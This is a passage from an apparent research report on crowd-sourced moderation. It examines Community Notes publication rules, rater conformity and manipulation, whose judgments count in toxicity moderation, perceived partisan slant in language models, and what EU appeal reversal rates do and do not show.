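Supporters of bridging can accept all of these figures and still think X's rule is right. They can argue, as Wojcik and colleagues did in favoring precision, that showing poor notes does more damage than withholding good ones. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was actually recent. X never published the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a post he later deleted. A looser rule might have put the note under the video. Laprevotte adds that the strict rule guards against verdicts based on a few unrepresentative early ratings and against coordinated support that is easy to organize.

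Supporters also argue that withholding contested notes protects the legitimacy of the rest. Despite the Los Angeles case, DiResta calls notes a "genuine answer" to distrust of professional fact-checkers. If X regularly displayed notes that one side rejected, that side might come to distrust Community Notes as it does fact-checkers. This is plausible, but it assumes that trust in published notes depends on hiding contested ones, which the experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues didn't test.

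Withholding notes can also make readers trust false posts more. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labeling some false headlines made people think the unlabeled ones were more accurate. Readers who know that X corrects false posts may likewise take a missing note as a sign that a claim has been checked and found accurate.

The argument from trust may be a good one about which notes X should display, but it gives developers no reason to treat a post without a note as harmless. If X withholds accurate notes when the camps disagree, developers should expect a contested post to lack a note whether the post is true or false.

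### Publishing by precedent

Disagreement isn't the only thing that keeps a note unpublished. Laprevotte's paper, from November 2026, argues that many notes simply have too few ratings. The penalty that X's model puts on a note's score works like about nine extra ratings that add nothing to the note's support. Let k be the number of real ratings, and let r be how far they exceed, on average, what the raters' leniency and politics would predict. Then:

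note score = r × k / (k + 9)

To reach the 0.4 threshold, a note needs an r of 0.42 if it has 200 ratings, 0.47 if it has 50, and 0.76 if it has only 10. An r of 0.76 is hard to reach when the highest possible rating is 1.

Laprevotte reconstructed X's main model and found 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only this test. About a third would eventually pass if they kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. But of the notes in that third that were at least 180 days old, 44% had received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

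Laprevotte proposes comparing each note with notes that X has already published. The comparison uses four measures for each of the two camps: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the center. To be published, a note must meet these conditions:

- It does at least as well on all eight measures as five or more published notes.
- No rejected note does at least as well as it on all eight.
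- Its total support reaches a fixed minimum, equivalent to about eight typical ratings.
- It would still qualify after one more strongly negative rating from either camp.

A thousand approvals from one camp would not be enough, because the note would still have less support from the other camp than the published notes do.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. X had published 91,670 of them. The new rule would have published 105,019, including three-quarters of those X had published and 35,945 that X had not. Using the rule alongside X's system would have increased the number of published notes by 39%. For notes that both systems published, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

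X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen users, and Laprevotte used their ratings to judge quality. Among ratings of "helpful" or "not helpful", 85.8% were "helpful" for notes that only the new rule would publish, 86.5% for notes that only X had published, and 92.0% for notes that both published. The added notes therefore seem about as good as X's more doubtful choices, but not as good as its typical ones. About a third of the added notes published early would no longer have qualified when their status became final. The ratings measure helpfulness, so they don't show whether the added notes were true.

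The new rule probably wouldn't have published the notes about the Los Angeles vote count. It requires a note to face no more opposition in either camp than the published notes it is compared with. For half of the notes it added, at most 6.4% of ratings were "not helpful". The rule would mainly help notes that too few people have rated. Notes that divide raters would mostly stay unpublished, which may be what X wants.

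### Checking the notes nobody sees

The evidence so far doesn't show how accurate the withheld notes are. X releases its notes, their ratings and their status history, so outside researchers could find out. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Meta publishes only the notes that its users have rated helpful, about 240 a day, so researchers can't check the ones it withholds. The Oversight Board said Meta had promised to release data "on par" with X's.

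An audit would draw random samples from five groups of notes: those still displayed, those no longer displayed, those that raters rejected, those with many ratings but no agreement, and those with few ratings. Each sample would include enough notes on politics, health and scams to compare the subjects. Reviewers with relevant expertise and different political views would check the notes against primary records, without seeing the ratings or X's decision. They would record separately whether each note was accurate and whether the post was misleading. With about 200 notes per group, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 97% to 90%.

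The heavily rated notes that never won agreement matter most for judging whether agreement tracks truth. If they were nearly as accurate as the published notes, the rule would mostly be screening out controversy, and X would be withholding true corrections to gain trust. If half of them were wrong, disagreement would be a useful sign of error, and the case for withholding them would be much stronger. Checking the notes that disappeared would similarly help show whether critics were reacting to errors or to politics.

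The researchers would also need a random sample of posts on which nobody had written a note, since these made up about three-quarters of the posts that Grok judged false. This would show how often such posts are misleading, and developers could use that rate to correct scores that treat them as harmless.

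## Whether the judgments stay independent

Galton's competitors won prizes for guessing close to the ox's true weight, so they had nothing to gain from predicting others' guesses. But X judges Community Notes raters by whether their ratings match the verdict that the ratings eventually produce, so a rater can benefit from predicting the crowd instead of judging the note.

### Rewards for agreeing with the outcome

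Twitter introduced this reward in September 2022 and called it Rating Impact. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Social Media Today, a contributor's score rises when they rate a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later reaches, and falls when the rating is the opposite. New contributors need a score of at least five before they can write notes, according to TechYes (2022). Writers lose that ability if raters reject three of their five latest notes. The scoring software also excludes raters whose ratings match the outcome too rarely.

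The rule makes sense because X has no list of correct verdicts to check ratings against, and someone who often agrees with verdicts that both camps support is probably rating with some care. According to the Community Notes documentation, only ratings made before a note's verdict count toward a rater's record, so raters can't improve their record by copying a verdict they can already see, though they can still try to guess it.

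Suppose a rating earns one point if it matches the verdict and loses one if it doesn't. A rater believes a note is accurate but expects that any verdict has an 80% chance of being "not helpful". An honest "helpful" rating would lose 0.6 points on average, a dishonest "not helpful" would gain 0.6, and skipping the note would leave the score unchanged. A rater who wants to earn the right to write notes therefore has a reason to conform or skip the note, and in both cases X doesn't get an honest judgment. Divisive notes also seldom get a verdict, so raters who want points have little reason to spend time on them.

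Alimohammadi and colleagues model conformity as a mixture:

rating = w × own judgment + (1 − w) × expected verdict

The weight that raters give their own judgment is w, which the researchers assume is lower for controversial notes. They prove that when w is below 1, X's estimate of helpfulness stays wrong for at least some notes, however many people rate them. For example, if raters give equal weight to their own judgment and the verdict they expect, and all expect a verdict 0.4 too low, their average rating will be 0.2 too low whether there are 50 raters or 50,000, because the shared expectation makes their errors correlated.

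### What changed after September 2022

To test whether raters behaved this way, Alimohammadi and colleagues ran X's published code on ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and estimated each rater's position week by week. They treated October 1, 2022 as the date the rule began to have an effect. The "minority side" is the smaller of the two camps on X's line.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
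| Minority raters' average distance from the center | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between viewpoint and rating, for 1,202 continuing users | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

The third row measures how well the match between a rater's position and a note's position predicted the rating. It follows the same 1,202 people, so the drop can't be due to newcomers.

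In the 12 weeks after the cutoff, the share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Their total number of ratings did not fall significantly, so they seem to have moved to safer notes rather than lost interest, a shift the points system would encourage.

The researchers conclude that the rule led minority raters to conform, but the drop in correlation could also have more favorable explanations. If raters began to judge notes on their merits instead of by party, their viewpoints would also predict their ratings less well, and X would welcome that change. Feedback might also have taught some raters what a good note looks like, which could have moved them toward the majority. The study has no independent measure of which notes were accurate, so it can't distinguish raters who learned from raters who conformed.

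### One date, several possible causes

The larger problem is that much else changed at Twitter that autumn. The company began showing notes to all US users in October. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) recounts that Elon Musk took over at the end of that month and laid off a significant part of the trust and safety team. The US held midterm elections in early November. For the 1,202 continuing users, the "after" period ran to January 1, so about 70% of it came after the takeover. Any of these events could have changed which posts people saw and how they rated the notes.

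Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter also relaxed its standard for a helpful note at about the same time, which complicates another of their findings. The share of posts whose first note became "helpful" rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% on other topics. Conformity might explain the smaller rise on controversial topics, but so might the looser standard, if more of the notes on other topics had been just short of the old one. The researchers' list of controversial topics is also debatable, since it includes the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo but leaves out climate change.

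Their best answer to these doubts is a comparison with newcomers. Between October 2022 and January 2023, the minority share fell from 31.4% to 24.8% among raters who had joined before the cutoff, but only from 50.3% to 49.5% among those who joined after it. The takeover and the election would presumably have affected both groups.

But the rule affected both groups too. Newcomers had at least as much reason to conform, since they had to earn the right to write notes. They may have conformed from their first rating, which would explain why they didn't shift later, but then it is surprising that half of them were on the minority side. The size of the effect also depends on the software. With a newer version of X's code, the researchers found a fall of 3.0 points among earlier raters instead of 6.6.

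X's public data would allow a sharper test of whether Rating Impact caused the change. Ratings made after a note gets its verdict don't affect a rater's score, so the rule gives people no reason to conform on those. If the rule caused the change, minority raters should have shifted more on ratings made before the verdict than on ratings made after it. The takeover and the election would have affected both kinds. The test would be imperfect because people who rate late can see the verdict, but that was also true before the rule.

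The way these people rated notes changed in late 2022. The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the rule caused the change, and it doesn't establish how large the rule's effect was.

### Trusting consistent raters instead

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a way to judge raters without rewarding agreement. Their method first fits X's usual model. It then measures how far each person's ratings typically fall from the model's predictions, and fits the model again with more weight on people whose ratings stay close:

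weight = 1 / average squared error of the rater's predictions

If one rater's ratings typically differ from the model's predictions by 0.2 and another's by 0.4, the first rater gets a weight of 25 and the second 6.25. A rater who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep a high weight, as long as the model can predict the disagreement.

On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. The researchers also prove that, if everyone rates honestly, these weights give the most precise estimate of helpfulness of any weighting of this kind.

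A rater can be predictable without being right. A strict partisan who approves every note that favors one side is easy to predict and would get a high weight. Someone who reads the sources and sometimes sides with opponents is harder to predict and could get a low weight, although bridging depends on people like that. Ratings from people who disagree about trust in institutions would also seem erratic if the model includes only a left-right dimension.

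The method removes the direct reward for matching the verdict, but the researchers leave open how people would respond to it. Raters who knew the rule might try to be consistent rather than honest.

### Peer prediction

Economists have a different method, called peer prediction, for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answers. It scores each person's answer against another person's, using a formula designed to make honesty the best strategy if others are honest too. Alimohammadi and colleagues draw the general lesson from this research that people should not help determine the target they are scored against.

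One version rewards two raters for agreeing on the same note, then subtracts how often they would agree on unrelated notes. Suppose half of all notes are accurate, and honest raters judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. Two honest raters will agree on 68% of the notes they both rate. Their ratings of unrelated notes will match 50% of the time, so each scores 18 points. If both called every note "not helpful", they would agree 100% of the time on both shared and unrelated notes and score zero.

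This removes the reward for lazy agreement but not for following a party line. If half the notes suit one camp, two raters from that camp who approve only those notes will agree on every shared note and on half of the unrelated ones, so they will score 50, far more than the honest pair. Comparing each rater with someone from the opposing camp would change that score to −50. It would still reward a false belief common to both camps, because people who believe the same rumor also agree more on the notes it concerns than on unrelated ones.

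### How many hostile raters the system can withstand

Some raters conform to protect their standing, but others want to keep particular notes hidden. The designers of Community Notes expected this kind of manipulation. Jay Baxter said in *The Making of Community Notes* that it was one reason not to simply add up votes, since anyone can study the public data and code.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well the design resists it. They created 20,000 artificial notes, each with a true level of helpfulness, and 10,750 artificial raters, each with a viewpoint and a degree of leniency. They generated about 1.8 million ratings, spread as unevenly as on X, and ran X's open-source algorithm on them. Because they had set each note's true helpfulness, they could count the algorithm's mistakes, which nobody can do directly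 with real ratings.

The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In a small test where everyone rated every note, it withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as X's, it withheld 30% to 40% of them in the most favorable case and more than 40% in most of the others. When raters differed greatly in leniency, it withheld more than 80%. When the notes were highly polarized, nearly 80% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

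The researchers then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. A group that targeted only notes favoring one side had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and it hardly affected notes favoring the other side. If the honest raters were polarized or chose notes according to side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the notes they targeted.

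X's filter, which uses raters' records, is supposed to remove such people. It worked while there were few of them, but above about 12%, they influenced the outcome enough that the filter no longer identified them as unreliable. Like Rating Impact, the filter measures raters against a verdict they help produce.

### How far the simulation applies to X

These percentages describe a simplified version of Community Notes. The artificial raters differ only in leniency and in their position on a single scale, and the hostile ones never slow down or change their goal. Truong and colleagues tested only the core model and its main filter. Alimohammadi and colleagues report that X's 2025 code also includes harassment detection, several rounds of reputation checks, estimates of uncertainty and other protections against abuse. X also holds notes briefly before publishing them and requires raters to have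 a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. The simulation can't show how much these measures would raise the 5% to 20% threshold.

The error rates also count near misses as failures. A note with a true helpfulness of 0.39 counts as unhelpful and one with 0.40 as helpful, though readers wouldn't notice the difference. In the most favorable case without hostile raters, the published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. Manipulation did much more damage than this ordinary error. With 25% hostile raters, the published notes in the targeted group were 55% less helpful than they should have been.

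Truong and colleagues find that as hostile raters increased, the publication rate for targeted notes fell from about 20% to about 1%. A drop that steep could alert a platform, but to notice it the platform would need to know which side each note favors, and the algorithm's own estimates of that can be unreliable.

### A small group with many ratings

The simulation chose its hostile raters at random, but some real raters are far more active than others. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analyzed 184 million ratings from about 1.3 million people between 2021 and December 2025. About 20% of the raters gave 80% of the ratings. Active raters also kept returning to notes on the same accounts. The researchers estimate that such a rater eventually rates notes on about 430 political accounts, compared with 970 if the rater chose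 accounts at random.

The most active tenth of raters were more polarized than the rest and leaned Republican on average. The researchers inferred this from the roughly 10% of ratings that were on notes about posts by known Democrats and Republicans. This measure of politics is uncertain because, if one party's posts really were misleading more often, a careful rater with no party loyalty would appear to favor the other party.

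Nudo and colleagues then removed the most active raters from the data and ran X's algorithm again. Without the top ten, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes, or 3%, lost their published status. Removing 10,000 people, about 0.8% of all raters, had a much larger effect. Of the notes rejected in either the original run or this one, only 69% were rejected in both.

This shows that a few people have a great deal of influence, but not that they use it badly. X's model holds back notes with few ratings, so removing any large batch of ratings will push some notes below the threshold. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of ratings from people chosen at random, but the study reports no such test. Some heavy users may also be doing useful work. The most active contributor is connected to a security company that automatically posts notes on cryptocurrency scams, according to Indicator's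 *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup*.

The concentration still matters for independence, because if the same person rates thousands of notes, any bias they have affects all of them. A developer who collected those notes as ground truth might believe that thousands of separate crowds had produced the labels, when many depended on the same few people.

### Campaigns to hide notes

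The clearest documented case of organized rating comes from the 2024 UK election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked to protect 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. They rated down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts and repeatedly argued, sometimes in identical words, that no note was needed. Two of the five were active almost only during the election. An unusually high share of the notes lost their "helpful" status. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts and says this may be the first documented case of its kind.

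Five accounts make up far less of X's raters than the 5% in the simulation, but they could be a substantial share of the people rating one note. Their effect is hard to measure because notes on political posts disappear more often than most anyway, and many genuine Conservative supporters would have objected to notes on the prime minister's posts during a campaign. Some of the group's objections were also correct, according to Indicator, so some of the notes that disappeared were no loss.

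In the US election that year, *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024), from the conservative outlet The Federalist, accused Kamala Harris's campaign of a similar effort. It based the accusation on a message from a user of the campaign's chat server. The message is evidence that somebody wanted volunteers to block notes, but not that any notes disappeared as a result.

A developer can't tell from a note's final status whether a campaign affected it. If a group hides accurate notes on one party's posts, an AI system trained on the remaining notes will learn from fewer examples of that party's falsehoods, and a test set drawn from the same notes won't reveal the gap.

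### Invited panels and volunteers

X and Meta let people sign up as contributors and choose which notes to rate. Meta keeps contributors anonymous so that people judge a note by its content rather than its author. Anonymity may reduce social pressure, but it doesn't stop an organized group from choosing to rate the same note.

Random invitations make it much harder for a group to dominate the ratings. Suppose 200 people in a pool of 200,000 want to hide a note. If they all volunteer to rate it and 100 other people do too, they make up two-thirds of the raters. If the platform instead draws a panel of 100 at random and everyone responds, the chance that any of the 200 are on it is only about 10%.

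In practice many people would ignore the invitation. If all the organized raters accepted but only one in twenty of the others did, the organized group would make up about 2% of respondents, twenty times its share of the pool but still far less than two-thirds. The panel also limits the influence of very active raters, because nobody can choose to judge thousands of notes.

X already has part of what it would need, namely the randomly chosen users whose ratings Laprevotte used to judge notes. But random selection protects only against people choosing what to rate. Panel members can still share a mistaken belief, and if their standing depended on matching the verdict, they would have the same reason to conform as volunteers do.

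Volunteers have some advantages over a random panel. Someone who follows a war closely may recognize an old photograph that a hundred randomly chosen people would accept as new. Panel members may also put less effort into a subject they don't care about. A platform could divide the work by letting volunteers find evidence and write notes while random panels decide which notes to publish. Panel members would then see the volunteers' evidence, but the volunteers couldn't choose who judges it.

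### An experiment to measure the cost of conformity

Only an experiment that changes the reward and nothing else could show how much conformity costs. A platform could randomly divide new contributors into three groups and tell each group how it would treat their ratings:

- The first group would gain or lose standing by matching the eventual verdict, as on X.
- The second would gain or lose standing through hidden test notes whose accuracy reviewers had already checked against records.
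- The third would keep the same standing whatever they said.

The platform would choose which notes each person rated, so that people could avoid the divisive ones only by declining to answer. It would calculate verdicts separately for each group, because otherwise conformity in the first group would change the verdicts for everyone. The experiment would have to run for several months, because people need time to learn what a rule rewards.

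All three groups would also rate notes that reviewers had checked but that didn't count toward anyone's score. These should include accurate notes that most raters reject and inaccurate ones that most raters like. If raters learn to judge better under the current rule, the first group should do better than the third on both kinds. If they learn to conform, it should do worse on both, and better only on notes where the majority is right.

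The experiment doesn't have to be large. Suppose minority raters with fixed standing approve 50% of the accurate but unpopular notes, and the current rule reduces that to 45%. If each rater judges 20 such notes and the correlation between any one rater's answers is 0.2, about 375 minority raters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The notes would have to be varied enough that a few unusual ones couldn't determine the result.

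The platform would then compare the groups' verdicts. If the first group's verdicts let through fewer accurate notes or more inaccurate ones than the third group's, the difference would be the harm done by rewarding agreement. A small difference would suggest that X's rule does little harm, even if some individuals conform. If the second group did best, the platform could keep rewarding good raters but score them against checked answers instead of the crowd's verdict.

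## Whose judgments are counted

Even if every rater judged honestly and independently, the result would depend on which people the platform asked. "The public" could mean a country's adults, a platform's users, the people a post attacks or whoever volunteers, and these groups don't all want the same posts removed.

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) tested how much it matters whose judgments are counted. They used an existing collection of 501,540 ratings, in which 16,221 Americans on Mechanical Turk judged 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. About five people rated each comment. These raters scored its toxicity from 0 to 4, then said whether to allow it, remove it or decide based on the context. They chose removal 15% of the time.

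After adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and politics, women chose removal 33% of the time on comments that divided the raters, and men 30%. Asian raters chose removal 39% of the time, Black raters 35% and Hispanic raters 33%, all more often than white raters. Lesbian, gay and bisexual raters chose it slightly more often than others, 33% against 31%. Differences in how toxic each group found the comments don't fully explain these gaps. Women wanted more comments removed than men did, even though they rated the same comments very slightly less toxic. Conservatives wanted more removed than liberals did.

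### What "protection" means

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams. They drew 20 raters at a time to match a chosen mix of people and looked at the comments those raters had judged. For each comment, they picked one team member who had rated it, and that person's recorded answer decided whether it came down. They repeated this 2,000 times for each mix and calculated how much each group benefited:

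protection = (average toxicity before − average toxicity of what stays up) / average toxicity before

The toxicity scores come from the group itself. In this invented example, women and men both start with an average of 1.5:

| | Women's score | Men's score |
|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Comment 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Comment 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Comment 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Protection if the team removes only comment 4 | 56% | 11% |
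| Protection if the team removes only comment 3 | −11% | 33% |

Protection here means removing comments that a group finds toxic, whether or not the comments are about that group. The measure doesn't account for the harm of silencing people. A team that removed everything a group found even slightly toxic would give that group 100% protection, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

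### Who gets the least protection

As the simulated teams went from 10% male to 90% male, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%. With a team that matched the US population, protection was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. With a team that matched Reddit's moderators, about three-quarters of whom are men, it was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. The less representative team therefore reduced women's protection and hardly changed men's.

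A representative team didn't give everyone equal protection. Chen and Lee tried four realistic team mixes, based on US adults, people who had done some moderating, people who hadn't, and Reddit's moderators. Black users had the least protection of the four racial groups under every mix, between 10.6% and 13.5%. LGB users had between 9.3% and 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. LGB users were as well protected as others only when LGB people made up more than about 40% of the team, though they are about 6% of US adults in the survey Chen and Lee used as a benchmark.

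Majority votes make it even harder for a small group to affect the outcome. If 15% of a large pool is Black, Black members will form the majority of a random five-person panel less than 3% of the time. When Chen and Lee simulated majority votes of five, Black users had less protection than white users until the pool was about 60% Black, and LGB users also had less protection until it was about 70% LGB.

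### How far to trust the percentages

The way the formula works explains part of the gap for Black and LGB users, though probably not all of it. Both groups scored the same comments nearly 0.3 points more toxic than white and non-LGB raters did, and the average score was about 1. If a team's removals lower every group's average by 0.18 points, that is an 18% reduction for a group that starts at 1.0 but only 14% for a group that starts at 1.3. The second group would seem less protected even though its average fell by the same amount.

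The figures for small groups are also hard to interpret because about 93% of the comments with any Hispanic rating had only one. When a Hispanic team member ruled on a comment, the "Hispanic" toxicity score was therefore usually that person's own. People tend to remove what they personally find toxic, so adding Hispanic members would raise Hispanic protection even if Hispanic people had no views in common.

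This may explain why two versions of the simulation disagree. In the main version, protection for Hispanic people fell from 26.6% with a representative team to about 15% with the less representative ones. In the other version, it fell by only 2.5 to 4 points. That version used a model to predict the votes of people who hadn't rated a comment, so most decisions came from someone other than the person who had scored the comment. The result for women is more secure, because 82% of the comments had ratings from at least two women. With predicted votes, women still went from 3.7 points less protection than men to 8.3 points more as women's share of the team rose from 10% to 90%.

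All the majority-vote results depend on these predictions, because five ratings per comment are too few to form panels with different mixes of raters. On the comments that a group found most toxic, the predicted votes reproduced only 69% to 81% of the real difference between that group and others, so the majority-vote results may understate how much the mix matters.

The raters were also younger and more educated than the country's population, and only 3% were Hispanic, compared with 14% in the benchmark survey. They gave their own opinions and had no platform rules to apply. Moderators who follow a long written policy might differ less by group, so the study is better evidence about norm questions than about rule questions.

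Individuals differed far more than groups did. The raters agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (0.14 on a measure similar to kappa), so knowing that someone is a woman does little to predict how she will vote on a given comment. A platform could match its raters to the population by sex and race and still end up with people whose standards are unusual. The simulations are good evidence that the choice of raters changes who benefits from moderation, but weaker evidence of how much, especially for the smallest groups. Chen and Lee suggest jury learning as a way for developers to choose raters openly.

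### Testing a charge of political bias

The choice of judges also matters when a party accuses a platform of bias. If fact-checkers find that the party's supporters share more falsehoods, the party can say that the fact-checkers are biased too. Some researchers have tried to answer this objection by using politically balanced panels as judges.

*Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four co-authors published in *Nature*. They followed 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half for Donald Trump and half for Joe Biden. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

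The researchers then checked which news sites these people had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for trustworthiness, and so did politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. If the fact-checkers' politics had created that difference, it should have shrunk when the balanced groups did the rating.

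The balanced ratings show that the two groups behaved differently, but not that Twitter treated them alike. In the invented figures below, a neutral platform and a biased one produce almost the same suspension rates, both close to the real ones:

| | Neutral platform | Biased platform |
|---|---|---|
| Biden group who share many bad links | 10% | 10% |
| Trump group who share many bad links | 60% | 40% |
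| Suspension rate for those Biden supporters | 30% | 30% |
| Suspension rate for those Trump supporters | 30% | 45% |
| Suspension rate for everyone else | 2% | 2% |
| **Biden group suspended overall** | **4.8%** | **4.8%** |
| **Trump group suspended overall** | **18.8%** | **19.2%** |

To tell these platforms apart, researchers would have to compare Trump and Biden supporters who had posted similar things. They would also need to know why Twitter suspended people, since it could have been for harassment or spam. Mosleh accepts that the analysis doesn't rule out bias and claims only that unequal suspensions don't prove it. That narrower claim is well supported, but it leaves open whether a platform should penalize people for sharing unreliable news at all, a question about norms that ratings of news sites can't settle.

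### More notes on Republican posts

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used Community Notes similarly in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. They examined 218,382 English notes, written between January 2023 and June 2024, that called posts misleading, and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed. Posts by Republicans received 2.3 times as many published notes as posts by Democrats. When the researchers used only one of their two methods of inferring party from followed accounts, the ratio was 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method.

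The ratio of 2.3 is the product of two smaller ratios. Contributors wrote 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts as on Democratic ones, and X published those notes about 1.5 times as often (10.4% against 6.8%). The number of notes written is weak evidence by itself, because opponents can write as many as they like. Contributors wrote 1,011 notes on Biden's posts, for example, but X published only 13.

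Renault and colleagues also considered whether the imbalance arose because Republicans post more or because most contributors are Democrats. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts, Democrats posted more. The imbalance was larger among published notes than among all notes. The researchers argue that if it came from having mostly Democratic contributors, it would be smaller among published notes, because publication requires agreement from both camps.

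This is good evidence that one party's raters didn't produce the result by outvoting the other's, but it has some limits. X balances the two camps only among its contributors, and Republicans who volunteer to rate notes may differ from other Republicans, for example by trusting official sources more. The comparison also counts posts rather than views, and widely seen posts probably attract more notes. X publishes fewer notes on divisive subjects, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for elections, so many of the posts that the parties argue about most have no published note. The difference between the parties might be larger or smaller on those posts.

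A balanced panel can therefore answer the complaint that the judges all came from one side. But like bridging, it can't correct a mistake that both sides share, and its members may not represent their parties. Someone also has to decide what counts as balance. A panel split equally between Democrats and Republicans would leave out independents, and a panel balanced by party could still leave out most of the people a hateful post targets.

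### When users rate an AI's politics

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used public perception as the measure of bias. According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, they put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers. On 18 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw a weaker left-leaning slant in the models of seven companies.

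Democrats had no obvious partisan reason to say this, so their agreement makes it hard to dismiss the result as Republican grievance. However, the study measured perceptions of bias, which can't establish that the models are biased. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) therefore goes too far when it reports that both parties agree that nearly all models "are significantly biased". Hall told Harrison that answers users think are neutral may not be factually correct, and that correct answers may not seem neutral.

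Perception matters more when people agree on the facts but rank values differently. Asked about the death penalty, one model argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw the answer as left-leaning, and it did leave out one side's main arguments. But the midpoint between American parties is not the midpoint in every country, and the same answer might seem unremarkable in one that abolished the death penalty decades ago.

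When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people saw less slant and trusted the answers more. A moderation system could be adjusted in the same way until supporters of both parties thought it fair. But if one party's supporters did post more falsehoods, a system could seem fair by ignoring some of those falsehoods.

### Why successful appeals aren't an error rate

Researchers choose whom to survey, but reports and appeals come from people who decide on their own to object. The European Union now collects figures on these objections. Its Digital Services Act lets users challenge a moderation decision with the platform and then take it to an independent dispute body whose rulings don't bind the platform.

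The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which is based on the platforms' filings, gives a reversal rate of 39% for the second half of 2025. Maynard calls this rate the closest thing the law provides to "a self-graded error rate".

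The rate can be far from the share of decisions that were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then:

share of appeals that succeed = E × a / (E × a + (1 − E) × b)

Here E is the share of removals that were wrong, a is the share of wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal, and b is the same share for rightly removed posts. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 40% of the wrong removals and 5% of the right ones, there will be 400 justified appeals and 450 unjustified ones, and 47% of appeals will succeed. If users instead appeal 20% of the right removals, only 18% of appeals will succeed. The platform's error rate is 10% in both cases. The success rate equals the error rate only when users are equally likely to appeal right and wrong removals.

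Platforms' own estimates of their error rates are much lower than their reversal rates. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the precision of its removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta calculates this by having people relabel samples of its enforcement actions, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. According to PPC Land, Facebook restored about 872,000 items after more than 3.5 million appeals in 2024, a reversal rate of roughly 25%, while its overturn rate for automated decisions was 7.47%.

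Reviewing a sample of moderation decisions avoids the bias in who complains and can detect a sudden rise in errors before users appeal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives. But Meta's reviewers apply Meta's policy and may share its blind spots, and precision doesn't count missed violations.

Reversal rates are equally hard to compare across platforms. Maynard lists 46.2% for TikTok and 9.6% for YouTube. YouTube's rate may be lower because it makes fewer mistakes, admits fewer of them or receives more hopeless appeals. It suspended users about 1.5 million times for clearly unfounded complaints, which suggests that hopeless appeals are at least part of the reason.

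### Winning by default

The dispute bodies are independent of the platforms, but their cases are even less typical. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission. Over the same period, TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2%. If that means 0.8% of the removals were wrong, TikTok made about 220,000 mistakes. The dispute bodies reviewed only about 1,800 cases from TikTok, Facebook and Instagram combined, so the 52% and 99.2% figures could both be correct.

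Many rulings are made without judging the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions by one dispute body between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the user won by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Where reviewers did see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting the defaults as disagreements would raise that rate to 88%.

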